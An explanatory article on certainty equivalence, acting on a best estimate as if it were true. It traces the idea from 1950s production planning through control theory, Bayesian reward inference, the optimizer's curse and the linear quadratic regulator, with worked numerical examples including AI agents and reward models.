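# Acting on a best guess as if it were true: certainty equivalence in control, planning, RLHF and AI agents

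## What does it mean to act on a best guess as if it were true?

Certainty equivalence is a way of making decisions under uncertainty. A decision-maker who does not know some relevant quantity, such as next month's sales or a customer's wishes, makes a best estimate of it and then chooses the action that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. The alternative is to consider every value that the evidence leaves open, weight each by its probability, and choose the action that does best on average. Economists developed certainty equivalence in the 1950s for planning factory production. Control engineers then adopted it, and much of artificial intelligence now uses it, often without the name.

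For example, a laptop's owner might type "get rid of the old project folder" to a program that manages the laptop's files. Based on past requests, the program assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner wanting the folder deleted and 0.3 to the owner wanting it out of sight but recoverable. It can delete the folder permanently or move it to an archive. In this example, if the owner wants the folder deleted, deleting is worth 10 and archiving is worth 7, since an archive still takes up disk space. If the owner wants it recoverable, archiving is worth 10 and deleting is worth −100.

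A program that acts on its best guess assumes that the owner wants deletion, compares 10 for deleting with 7 for archiving, and deletes. A program that averages over both cases gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 for deleting and 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.9 for archiving, so it archives. Both programs have the same evidence and scores, but the first leaves out the possible loss of 100 because it has already dropped the case where the owner doesn't want deletion.

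### The two rules and their vocabulary

Write θ for the unknown quantity, a for an action, and U(a, θ) for the value of the action if θ is the truth. The posterior, p(θ | data), is the probability distribution over θ once the data are in. A point estimate, θ̂, is one value that stands in for θ, usually the posterior's mean or its most likely value. (On the laptop it has to be the most likely value, as "delete" and "keep" have no mean.) The two rules are then:

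- Certainty-equivalent action: the a that maximizes U(a, θ̂).
- Bayesian action: the a that maximizes Σ p(θ | data) · U(a, θ), summed over every possible θ.

Another name for the averaging in the Bayesian rule is marginalizing over θ.

Most real decisions come in series. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns to act from numerical rewards, has a notation that covers nearly all of them. Szepesvári, in *Some outstanding challenges in reinforcement learning*, sets out the problem in three equations:

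- Xₜ₊₁ = f_θ(Xₜ, Aₜ, Wₜ)
- Yₜ₊₁ = g_θ(Xₜ, Aₜ, Wₜ)
- Rₜ₊₁ = r_θ(Xₜ, Aₜ, Wₜ)

Here X is the state of the world, A is the machine's action, W is random noise, Y is what the machine observes, and R is the reward, a number that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the machine has observed so far. A good policy has a high expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the machine sees the state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and random noise. If it sees only Y, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the machine has to infer the state from its observations. A POMDP can include an unknown goal as another hidden part of the state.

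The noise W is like tomorrow's coin toss, which no amount of past data will reveal. The parameter θ is also unknown, but it is fixed, so more data can narrow it down. This reducible uncertainty is called epistemic. When the model is a large neural network, computing an exact posterior over θ is infeasible, so engineers often train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points or different portions of the data. Where the networks disagree, the data are probably insufficient to determine the answer. Averaging an action's value across the networks roughly approximates averaging it over the posterior.

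A method can therefore average over one unknown and still be certainty equivalent with respect to another. *Gaussian behaviors* (2025), a paper on controlling a system from recorded data, chooses inputs that minimize an expected cost. It still classes this as a certainty-equivalence approach because the expectation accounts for noise in the estimated model but not for error in the estimate. The baseline in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) ignores both sources of uncertainty by setting θ to its mean and dropping the noise.

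### The paint factory and the theorem

The idea began with a scheduling problem in the early 1950s, when a team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh was working on industrial planning with money from the US Air Force and Navy. Its test case, as Klein recounts in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, was a paint factory whose managers had to set production, workforce and stocks each month without knowing future sales. In principle, solving this problem required a full probability distribution for demand, but the factory did not have the data for one. The team also wanted a rule that a middle manager could work out on a desk calculator.

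Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon approximated the factory's costs by a quadratic function, a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at the ideal level. Too much stock means storage bills, and too little means back orders and extra machine setups. With costs of that shape, only the expected value of future sales affected the decision. They reported that setting up the rule took one person three hours, and each monthly decision took five minutes. They compared the rule with six years of the factory's records and concluded that it would have cut costs by 8.5% a year.

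Acting on the mean is optimal under squared error because uncertainty adds only a constant to the expected loss. Suppose a heating controller serves an office worker who prefers either 18 or 22 degrees, with equal odds, and discomfort grows with the square of the error. The expected discomfort at temperature a is (a − 20)² + 4. The 4 is the variance of the worker's preference, which does not depend on a, so the best setting is the mean, 20, even though the worker certainly does not prefer that temperature. *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a set of lecture notes, proves the general case in the same way, by splitting the expected squared distance between a and an unknown w into the squared distance from a to the mean of w, plus a term that does not contain a.

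Simon (1956) proved the result for plans that run over many periods. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, also established it for the first action of an optimal plan. Sources assign credit slightly differently. The 2024 lecture notes attribute the term to Simon but a similar result to a 1954 paper by Theil, while Theil elsewhere credits Simon with the theorem and himself with generalizing it.

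Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, give a modern statement. The planner's situation has a part x that decisions influence, such as stock in the warehouse, and a part z that they do not, such as demand. The theorem needs the following:

- The payoff in each period is quadratic in x, z and the decision u.
- x and z both change by linear rules.
- Random shocks enter the rule for z additively, and they are Gaussian (bell-curve distributed) with mean zero.

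The planner can then proceed in two steps. First, the planner assumes perfect foresight and finds the best decision as a function of x and the whole future path of z. Second, the planner computes the expected value of each future z from what has happened so far and substitutes these forecasts for the known path. The resulting rule is exactly optimal for the original, uncertain problem. This result also holds without the Gaussian condition. In the version in QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence*, the best forecast may be a nonlinear function of the data, but the decision is still linear in the forecasts.

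The procedure separates forecasting, which uses statistics about demand but no costs, from optimization, which uses the costs and the technology but not those statistics. If demand starts to behave differently, only the forecasts need redoing.

The planner also repeats both steps every period. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil works through an example in which a government sets a national savings rate without knowing future population growth. The government's preferences are quadratic, with penalties for abrupt changes in the savings rate and for missing a target for the growth of consumption per head. In the first year, the government replaces every unknown growth rate with its expected value and solves an ordinary maximization problem. A year later, it repeats the procedure with new forecasts, treating the second year as the first. Theil remarks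 that this disposes of uncertainty in "an almost trivial way".

Uncertainty still makes the planner worse off, even though it doesn't change the best decision rule. QuantEcon solves a small example in which each period's state is 0.9 times the previous state, plus the decision and a random shock. As the standard deviation of the shocks rises from 0 to 3, the best decision remains about −0.52 times the current state, but the expected loss grows with the square of that standard deviation.

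The theorem does not cover doubt about the model. Hansen and Sargent point out that Simon's and Theil's planner knows the equations and lacks only the future shocks. In the notation above, the theorem deals with uncertainty about W, whereas most of its present-day uses in AI involve uncertainty about θ. Hansen and Sargent do give a version for a planner who distrusts the model. The optimization step stays the same, but the forecasts have to come from a model deliberately distorted towards bad outcomes.

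### Theorem and shortcut

Economists use the similar term "certainty equivalent" for a different idea, the sure sum that a person values as much as a gamble. Suppose someone's satisfaction equals the square root of the dollars they receive, and a coin toss pays $100 or nothing. The average satisfaction is 5, which a sure $25 would also give, so the certainty equivalent is $25, although the average payout is $50. The $25 depends on the whole spread of outcomes, whereas certainty equivalence in Simon's sense ignores the spread and uses only the $50 average.

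In control theory, "certainty equivalence" can refer to a control law or a property, and confusing the two makes the shortcut look safer than it is. Van de Water and Willems (1981) distinguish them in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*. The control law is a method that a designer can try on almost any problem. A problem has the certainty-equivalence property if that method gives the best possible control. *The Adaptive LQ Regulator* (2019) calls the property a "fortuitous occurrence", which seems right.

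Van de Water and Willems show that replacing an unknown by its mean can give different answers for the same system, depending on how the unknown is described. Suppose a quantity is 1 or 9 with equal odds. Its mean is 5. If we describe it instead as the square of a number that is 1 or 3, that number has mean 2, which gives an estimate of 4. They propose working out the best action for each possible value and then averaging the actions. This works for a valve or throttle setting, but not for a choice between deleting a folder and archiving it. In most AI systems the designer has to pick an estimate, and the way the unknown is described can affect the resulting action.

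Engineers use certainty equivalence knowing that it may not be optimal. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) classes it as "suboptimal control". The controller fixes all future unknowns at typical values, solves the resulting easier problem, carries out only the first action, and then repeats the process. In one of the course's examples, computers share a communication channel, and a message gets through only if exactly one of them transmits. With n messages waiting, each should be sent with probability 1/n. Since n can't be observed directly, the controller estimates it from past successes, silences and collisions, and uses the estimate as if it were exact.

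How much worse the best-guess action can be than the best available action depends on the problem. The *Certainty equivalence* notes replace squared distance with plain distance and prove that the best-guess action then gives an expected distance at most three times the minimum, a bound that is tight. Suppose the action must be −1 or +1, and the unknown is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 0, equally far from both actions, so the recipe may give +1. The expected distance is then 2.96, compared with 1 for −1. For arbitrary cost functions, like those of the laptop program, there is no such bound.

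In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described the quadratic rule as optimal for a simplified world and, "at best", satisfactory for the real one. In adaptive control, a controller learns about a system while running it. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), estimating and acting at the same time makes the combined system so nonlinear that a strict use of the principle is "difficult if not impossible". Researchers therefore usually look first for a controller that keeps the system stable, and give up on finding the optimal one.

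The shortcut now appears wherever a machine acts on something it has learned. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) describes the control version as "treating the fitted model as the truth", and the phrase also fits the other cases. A planner may search a world model, which is a learned predictor of what happens next given a state and an action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to score outputs as people would, then train a language model to earn high scores from it. Systems that infer people's goals from their behavior rely on a human model, which links what people want to what they do. An agent is a language model inside a program that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps, and it has to choose an interpretation of its instructions. The table lists the point estimate in each design and what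 averaging would use instead.

| Design | What the machine takes as true | What averaging would use |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive control | One estimate of the dynamics, the rules by which the system moves | All dynamics that fit the measurements, weighted by probability |
| Planning | One learned world model | A posterior over world models, or an ensemble |
| RLHF | One reward model | The range of reward functions that fit people's judgments |
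| Goal inference | One human model | Several accounts of how people's wishes lead to their behavior |
| Language-model agent | One reading of the instruction | Every plausible reading, with its probability |

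## When does averaging over uncertainty change the best action?

Averaging over uncertainty often leads to the same action as a good estimate. The clearest case is an agent that knows how its environment responds to its actions, is unsure only about the reward, and cannot learn more about it. This agent acts the same way if it replaces its distribution over reward functions with its mean. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this result "well known". The proof is short, and its assumptions help identify when an estimate is no longer good enough.

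### Why the mean reward is enough

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result while working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function by watching an expert act. Take any policy π. Since the agent knows the dynamics, it can work out how much time it would spend in each state s if it followed π, giving less weight to later visits if later rewards count for less. Call this amount w_π(s). The value of the policy under a reward function R is a sum over states:

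V(π, R) = Σ w_π(s) · R(s)

The weights w_π(s) depend on the policy and the dynamics, but not on the reward. Expectation is linear, which means that the average of a weighted sum equals the same weighted sum of the averages. So:

E[V(π, R)] = Σ w_π(s) · E[R(s)] = V(π, E[R])

Every policy therefore gets the same score whether the agent averages over all the reward functions or uses only their mean, so the same policy is best in both cases. This holds even if rewards in different states are correlated.

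For example, suppose a cleaning robot can follow one of two schedules. Schedule A has 6 hours in the kitchen and 2 in the study, and schedule B has 3 in the kitchen and 5 in the study. An hour in the kitchen is worth 1. An hour in the study is worth 4 if the owner wants it cleaned, which has probability 0.3, and −1 if the owner wants the papers there left alone. Schedule A is then worth 14 or 4, with an expected value of 7, and schedule B is worth 23 or −2, with an expected value of 5.5. Using only the mean value of an hour in the study, which is 0.5, gives the same values, 6 + 1 = 7 for A and 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 for B.

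*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the same policy also minimizes expected regret, the average shortfall in value from the best policy for the true reward. The best achievable value under each reward function doesn't depend on which policy the agent chooses, so the policy with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected regret.

Ramachandran and Amir's proof applies to problems with finitely many states. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends it to continuous states, such as the positions of a robot arm. The extension requires bounded rewards, and either a discount on later rewards or a point after which rewards stop. These conditions keep the total reward finite, which allows the proof to swap the order of averaging over rewards and over random events.

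The theorem is about expected total reward. If an agent instead maximizes its worst-case total, or the expected square root of its total, the spread of possible rewards can change the best action even when the mean stays the same.

### The most likely value is not the mean

The theorem does not hold if the estimate is the most likely reward function rather than the mean. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0. An agent that assumes the most likely value expects to gain 1, so it acts. But the mean is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it should do nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing only if the probability of the bad outcome is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, but an agent that uses the most likely value acts whenever that probability is below 50%.

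An agent that looks only at the most likely value can also miss a good opportunity. If the action is worth −1 with probability 0.9 and +20 with probability 0.1, its mean is 1.1, but the agent rejects it because its most likely value is −1.

The laptop program that deleted its owner's folder made this mistake. It needed only one number for each action, the mean score, and if it had compared those, it would have archived the folder instead.

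An agent also needs to average the reward rather than a quantity that determines it. Suppose a customer will be home to receive a parcel either only at noon or only at 2 p.m., with equal odds, and a delivery is worth 1 if the customer is home and 0 otherwise. The mean time is 1 p.m., when a delivery is worthless. The mean reward is 0.5 for a delivery at noon or 2 p.m. and 0 for one at 1 p.m., so a courier who maximizes mean reward will choose noon or 2 p.m.

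The loss used to train a reward predictor affects which estimate it learns. Ramachandran and Amir note that the posterior mean minimizes expected squared error, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore use squared error to train a network to predict rewards from examples of people's behavior. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions converge to the posterior mean. Once they converge, a policy that is optimal for the predicted rewards is also optimal on average over the full posterior distribution, even though the network never represents that distribution.

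Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using the most likely reward function instead of the posterior mean. Their example has five states in a row, with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The best policy is always to try to move right. Even when the learner is shown the correct action in every state, the posterior-mean reward leads to the wrong action at the left end, while the most likely reward leads to the correct action in every state.

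This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only guarantees the best average over the posterior. The human model in the example allows the expert to make mistakes, so the posterior gives some probability to reward functions under which the expert chose badly. If we were certain that the expert never errs, we would give those reward functions zero probability. The expert's policy would then also be optimal for the mean reward, because linear inequalities define the set of rewards that make a policy optimal, and any average of rewards in that set is also in it. So the example is better evidence against that human model than against using the mean.

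Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on four simulated grid problems. Given the correct prior, their method lost less value than the posterior mean on all four. The gap varied, with losses of 0.16 against 2.21 on one problem and 0.45 against 0.54 on another. But they had to approximate the mean by random sampling, so slow sampling may explain part of the difference.

### When the unknown multiplies the action

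The mean-reward theorem assumes known dynamics. If the agent doesn't know how large an effect its actions have, planning as if the effect equals its mean can make it act too strongly. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) studied this problem for economic policy, where a government or central bank must choose the size of an intervention without knowing exactly how the economy will respond.

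Let u be the size of the action and θu its outcome, where θ has mean θ̄ and variance σ². The aim is to get the outcome close to a target y*, and the loss is the squared error. The expected loss is:

E[(θu − y*)²] = (θ̄u − y*)² + σ²u²

The first term is the squared error of the average outcome, and the second is the outcome's variance. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2θ̄(θ̄u − y*) + 2σ²u = 0, so the best action is:

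u = θ̄y* / (θ̄² + σ²)

The certainty-equivalent action is y*/θ̄. If θ̄ = 1, σ = 1 and y* = 10, this action is 10, whereas the action under Brainard's rule is 5. An action of 10 hits the target on average but has an expected loss of 0 + 100 = 100, while an action of 5 misses by 5 on average and has an expected loss of 25 + 25 = 50.

Here uncertainty adds σ²u² to the loss instead of the constant in Simon's theorem, and the decision-maker can reduce that term by doing less.

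The size of the correction depends only on v = σ/θ̄, the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, writes Brainard's action as the certainty-equivalent action multiplied by 1/(1 + v²). The certainty-equivalent action therefore has 1 + v² times the minimum expected loss. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, the best action is about 1% smaller than the certainty-equivalent one, and ignoring the uncertainty raises the expected loss by 1%. If it is half the mean, the best action is 20% smaller, and ignoring the uncertainty raises the expected loss by 25%. So a moderately accurate estimate is usually good enough in this kind of problem.

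Martin applies the rule to a central bank that raises interest rates to bring inflation back to a target. In the model, next period's deviation from the target is a times the current deviation, minus b times the interest rate's distance from its neutral level, plus a random shock. A bank that knows a and b offsets the whole deviation at once. A bank that is uncertain about b offsets only part of it and leaves the rest for later periods. If a has a mean of 1 and b's standard deviation equals its mean, a deviation of 10 points shrinks on average to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The uncertain bank's interest-rate moves, adjusted for expected inflation, add up to the same total as when it knows a and b, but they are spread over more periods.

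Averaging over uncertainty can also make the best response stronger. Martin shows that this can happen when a and b are correlated. Suppose that the deviation is 1 and that either a = 0 and b = 0.5, or a = 2 and b = 1.5, with equal odds. Both a and b have a mean of 1, so the certainty-equivalent response is 1. The best response is 1.2, which lowers the expected squared deviation from 0.25 to 0.20. The stronger response does better because interest rates have more effect (b is larger) when inflation would otherwise persist (a is larger). Martin reports that studies using US and British data found little support for more active policy, while a study of Australia found that accounting for uncertainty about the coefficients led to a more active rule.

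Stronger action can be best even without such a correlation. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, compares three kinds of uncertainty in a simple economic model. Uncertainty about an added shock leaves the best action unchanged, and uncertainty about the action's own coefficient makes it weaker. Uncertainty about the state's coefficient, which determines how much of the present gap carries over to the next period, makes the best action stronger.

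Suppose the next gap is ax + u, where x is the present gap, u is the action, and a is drawn independently each period with mean 1 and variance s. The planner minimizes the expected sum of the squared gaps in the next two periods and the squares of both actions. In the second period, the best action cancels half of the expected gap. Each unit of squared gap left after the first action therefore adds K = 1.5 + s to the expected total, so the best first action is −Kx/(K + 1). For a gap of 10, that action is −6 with no uncertainty and about −7.1 with s = 1. The larger action is better under uncertainty because a multiplies whatever gap remains, so shrinking the gap early reduces the variance of the next one.

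This effect requires at least two periods and a penalty on acting. Without the penalty, the planner would cancel the whole expected gap immediately in either case. Shupp also gives a model of wage and price controls in which uncertainty about the action's coefficient can make the best response stronger, because the loss in that model depends on the product of the action and the state.

### When the unknown compounds

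In Shupp's model, each period has a new random coefficient. An unknown that stays the same for the whole plan can have a much larger effect because its consequences compound.

Suppose mold covers 1 square meter of a warehouse wall. Its area is multiplied by the same factor every week, and that factor is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. Removing the mold now costs as much as the damage from 2 square meters of mold in 20 weeks. The mean factor is 1, so an owner who uses it predicts an area of 1 square meter after 20 weeks and leaves the mold alone. But the area will be either 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 or 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.73 square meters, which averages to about 3.4, so the owner should remove the mold now.

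The error grows with the length of the plan. The average area is 1.1 after 5 weeks and about 59 after 50 weeks, while the prediction from the mean factor is still 1. The error also depends on the factor being fixed. If the factor were redrawn independently each week, the average area would be exactly 1 at every date, and using the mean would be correct. So two sources of uncertainty that give the same predictions for one week can require different decisions over twenty. A planner that models a fixed unknown as independent noise at each step can miss this difference.

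The same problem occurs in Markov decision processes. The weights w_π(s) in the mean-reward proof come from the transition probabilities, and over several steps they are generally not linear in those probabilities. A policy's average value across several possible models therefore need not equal its value under the average model.

*Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) gives a casino example in which averaging over uncertainty makes the best fixed policy a random one. Each visit to the gambling state costs the player 1 unit, and the player doesn't know the chance of winning. Never playing is worth 1 on average across the possible casinos, and always playing is worth −45.55. The best fixed policy is to play with probability 0.69 on each visit and otherwise leave, which is worth about 1.34. For a single known casino, there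 is always a best policy that doesn't randomize, so a player who acted on a point estimate would have no reason to randomize.

The comparison covers only players who behave the same way on every visit. A player with memory could also use past wins and losses to judge the odds.

### When the agent can learn before acting

The mean-reward theorem assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasize that this assumption fails when a person can press an off switch, because the person's decision is evidence about the reward. It also fails whenever an agent can run a test, ask a question or wait for more data.

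The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before having to act. If the agent can learn θ exactly, it is:

E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

Both maxima are over the action a. In the first term, the agent learns θ before choosing, and in the second it chooses without knowing θ. The difference is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. For unknown rewards, this matches Choi and Kim's result that the value of the best policy is a convex function of the reward, so the average of that value over possible rewards is at least as large as the value at the average reward.

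In the earlier example, an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Without more information, the best choice is to do nothing, for a value of 0. If the agent can find out the truth first, it acts only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.9. A test that is right 90% of the time is also useful. If the agent acts only when the test result is favorable, it gains 1 with probability 0.81 and loses 20 with probability 0.01, for an expected value of 0.81 − 0.20 = 0.61. The agent should therefore run the test if doing so reduces the expected value by less than 0.61.

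An agent that has replaced its distribution over reward functions with a single function will never give up reward to test which function is correct. It treats that function as known, so it calculates that the value of further information about the reward is zero. This is true even if the function is the posterior mean. The mean is enough to choose among actions when the agent can't learn anything more, but not to decide whether to learn more.

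When information will arrive whatever the agent does, the agent has no reason to experiment, but it may have a reason to wait or to choose an action it can undo. In other cases, what the agent learns depends on how it acts. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, use Feldbaum's term "dual effect" for a control action that affects both the state of the system and the accuracy of later estimates. Such an action can be worth taking partly as an experiment, which they call probing.

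The table compares three ways of choosing the first action when a controller has to keep a system near zero for two periods while a constant force pushes it away. The controller doesn't know the gain, the number that multiplies its action. The certainty-equivalent controller uses the mean gain. The averaging controller accounts for uncertainty about the gain, but plans as if no more observations will arrive. The optimal controller also accounts for what it will learn. All three use the same averaging rule in the second period, so they differ only in how they choose the first action. Each cell gives the first action, followed by the average cost over 10,000 simulated runs.

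| Case | Certainty-equivalent | Averaging | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain −0.5 | 5.30, cost 17.18 | 2.69, cost 12.53 | 2.46, cost 12.50 |
| Mean gain 0 | 0, cost 24.10 | 0, cost 24.10 | 1.67, cost 17.60 |
| No penalty on the state after the first period | 0.34, cost 0.656 | 0.49, cost 0.633 | 0.85, cost 0.605 |

In the first case, the main problem is that the certainty-equivalent action is too strong, which is the error Brainard's rule corrects. Averaging over the uncertainty fixes nearly all of this error, and planning to learn adds almost no further improvement.

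In the second case, the action has no effect on average, so both simpler controllers do nothing. They therefore learn nothing about the gain and do nothing again in the second period. The optimal controller acts to learn the sign of the gain, which cuts the cost by 27%. Averaging over uncertainty doesn't help here unless the controller also plans to learn.

In the third case, only the final state counts, so experimenting with the first action carries little penalty. The optimal first action is two and a half times the certainty-equivalent one. So the best action can be stronger than the certainty-equivalent one because it aids learning, or weaker because its effect is uncertain.

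### Choosing the best of many noisy estimates

Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of them is likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this problem the optimizer's curse. It occurs because choosing the option with the highest estimate favors not only good options but also those whose estimates happen to have large positive errors.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly 0. The estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, reaching about 2.5 with 100 options that are all worth 0. It is smaller when the options differ a lot in true value, which remained true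 after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulation figures in 2007.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how good such options usually are. Suppose the true values of options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If an estimate x has error variance s², the posterior mean is:

x / (1 + s²)

Suppose the true values of the options have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 5 with an error variance of 4, and option B has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 0.25. The posterior mean is 5/5 = 1.0 for A and 3/1.25 = 2.4 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower estimate. Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism". If the prior and the error variances are right, the posterior mean of the chosen option is correct on average, however many options were compared.

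If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options share a prior, the adjustment shrinks them all by the same proportion. A decision-maker who skips it will expect too much but pick the same option. The action changes when some estimates are noisier than others, as above, or when one alternative has a known value. With an error variance of 4, an estimate of 3 shrinks to 0.6, so the decision-maker should prefer an alternative known to be worth 1.

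The main weakness of this calculation is that it depends on the prior. If the true values had a variance of 25 instead of 1, the posterior means would be about 4.3 for A and 3.0 for B, and A would be the right choice. The ranking changes at a prior variance of about 5.4. A decision-maker therefore needs some evidence about how much options of this type vary, such as a record of past choices and how they turned out. Hierarchical Bayesian methods can estimate this variation from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that Smith and Winkler used such methods, as did a similar paper published a year later.

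The adjustment also differs from pessimism. It raises estimates below the prior mean and lowers those above it, whereas a pessimistic rule for reward models lowers uncertain scores more than averaging would.

The optimizer's curse is compatible with the mean-reward theorem because the theorem uses the posterior mean. A raw estimate can be unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions, and still differ from the posterior mean, so the theorem gives no guarantee when raw estimates are used instead.

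### A checklist

A designer can ask four questions to check whether a point estimate is good enough. If all four answers are no and the goal is to maximize expected reward, averaging over the uncertainty would lead to the same action as using the estimate.

1. **Is the estimate something other than the mean reward?** If so, a small chance of a large loss may have dropped out. The designer should average the score of each action over the possibilities.
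2. **Does the unknown multiply the action or compound over time?** For a multiplier, the designer should compare its standard deviation with its mean. For a long plan, the designer should run the whole plan under each plausible value and average the results.
3. **Can the agent learn something before a later choice?** If so, the designer should compare the value of information with the cost of a test, a question or a delay.
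4. **Did the option win a comparison of many noisy estimates?** If so, the designer should shrink each estimate toward the prior according to its own error variance, and then compare the options again.

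## How good is the shortcut when the dynamics are estimated from data?

When an engineer estimates a system's dynamics from measurements, the unknown quantities multiply the action and their effects compound over time, so averaging over the uncertainty usually changes the best action. But on control theory's standard test problem, ignoring the uncertainty worsens performance only slightly once the estimate is good, because the loss grows with the square of the estimation error. With a poor estimate, ignoring it can make the system unstable.

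### Computing a controller from estimates

The test problem is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Its state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and its input u is another list, such as motor forces. They follow the rule:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, B describes how the input affects the state, and w is random noise with mean zero. The goal is to minimize the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q sets the penalty for the state being away from zero and R sets the penalty for control effort.

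If the engineer knows A and B, Simon and Theil's theorem applies, and the best controller is the same as it would be without noise. It has the form u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix. To find K, the engineer solves the Riccati equation for a matrix P and then substitutes P into a second formula:

- P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA
- K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

If A and B are unknown, the engineer can feed random inputs into the system, record the states that follow, and choose the matrices Â and B̂ that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The engineer then finds the certainty-equivalent controller by solving the two equations with Â and B̂ in place of A and B, without accounting for errors in the estimates.

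The accuracy of the estimated dynamics depends on the system as well as the amount of data. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, give the example of a single number that follows xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + wₜ, with a between −1 and 1. After T steps, the estimate of a has a standard error of about √((1 − a²)/T). Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 7,500 steps if a = 0.5, but only 1,900 if a = 0.9. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that heavily damped systems are easy to control but hard to estimate, and unstable systems are the reverse.

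### Why small errors are cheap

Suppose a system follows x' = 2x + bu + w, where x' is the next state and the noise has variance 1. The cost is the average squared state, with no penalty on effort. The engineer knows the 2 and estimates b as 1, so the certainty-equivalent input is u = −2x, which should cancel the state in one step. In fact the next state is (2 − 2b)x + w, and the state's long-run variance is:

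1 / (1 − (2 − 2b)²)

The minimum variance is 1. The variance is about 1.04 if the true b is 0.9, and 2.8 if it is 0.6. If b is 0.5 or less, the input is too weak to contain the state, and the variance grows without limit. It also grows without limit if b is 1.5 or more, where the input overcorrects.

If ε is the size of the error in b, the excess cost is 4ε²/(1 − 4ε²). Doubling a small error from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the excess cost about fourfold, from 1% to 4%. The error must stay below 0.5 because the state doubles at each step when left uncontrolled. If it grew tenfold instead, an error of 0.1 would be enough to lose control.

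Mania, Tu and Recht, in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that the ε² pattern holds for LQR in general. They assume that the errors in Â and B̂ each have size at most ε, where the size of an error matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. The proof has three steps:

1. For small ε, the error in the solution of the Riccati equation is at most proportional to ε.
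2. The error in the controller, K̂ − K, is therefore also at most proportional to ε.
3. The excess cost is exactly the trace of Σ(K̂ − K)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(K̂ − K), where Σ is the covariance of the state under K̂. Since K̂ − K appears twice, the excess is at most proportional to ε².

The third step works because K minimizes a smooth cost function, so any small change to K hardly raises the cost.

The result holds only when ε is below a threshold that depends on the system, and its constants are too large to help an engineer decide how much data to collect. One version of the bound contains Γ¹⁵, where Γ is 1 plus the size of the largest of A, B, P and K. For Γ = 3, that factor alone is over 14 million.

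Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a robust controller to keep the system stable for every A and B within a margin of error around the estimates. Their bound on its excess cost is proportional to ε. Estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, so the certainty-equivalent bound shrinks as 1/N and the robust one as 1/√N. But ε has to be much smaller for the certainty-equivalent guarantee to apply, including its guarantee of stability, than for the robust one.

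Both guarantees are upper limits, so a worse guarantee doesn't prove that a controller is worse. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a rate of 1/N for a slightly different robust controller, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best controller. Robustness therefore doesn't require a slower rate. The leading term in their robust guarantee is still at least as large as the one in the certainty-equivalent guarantee, and they conjecture that this gap is real.

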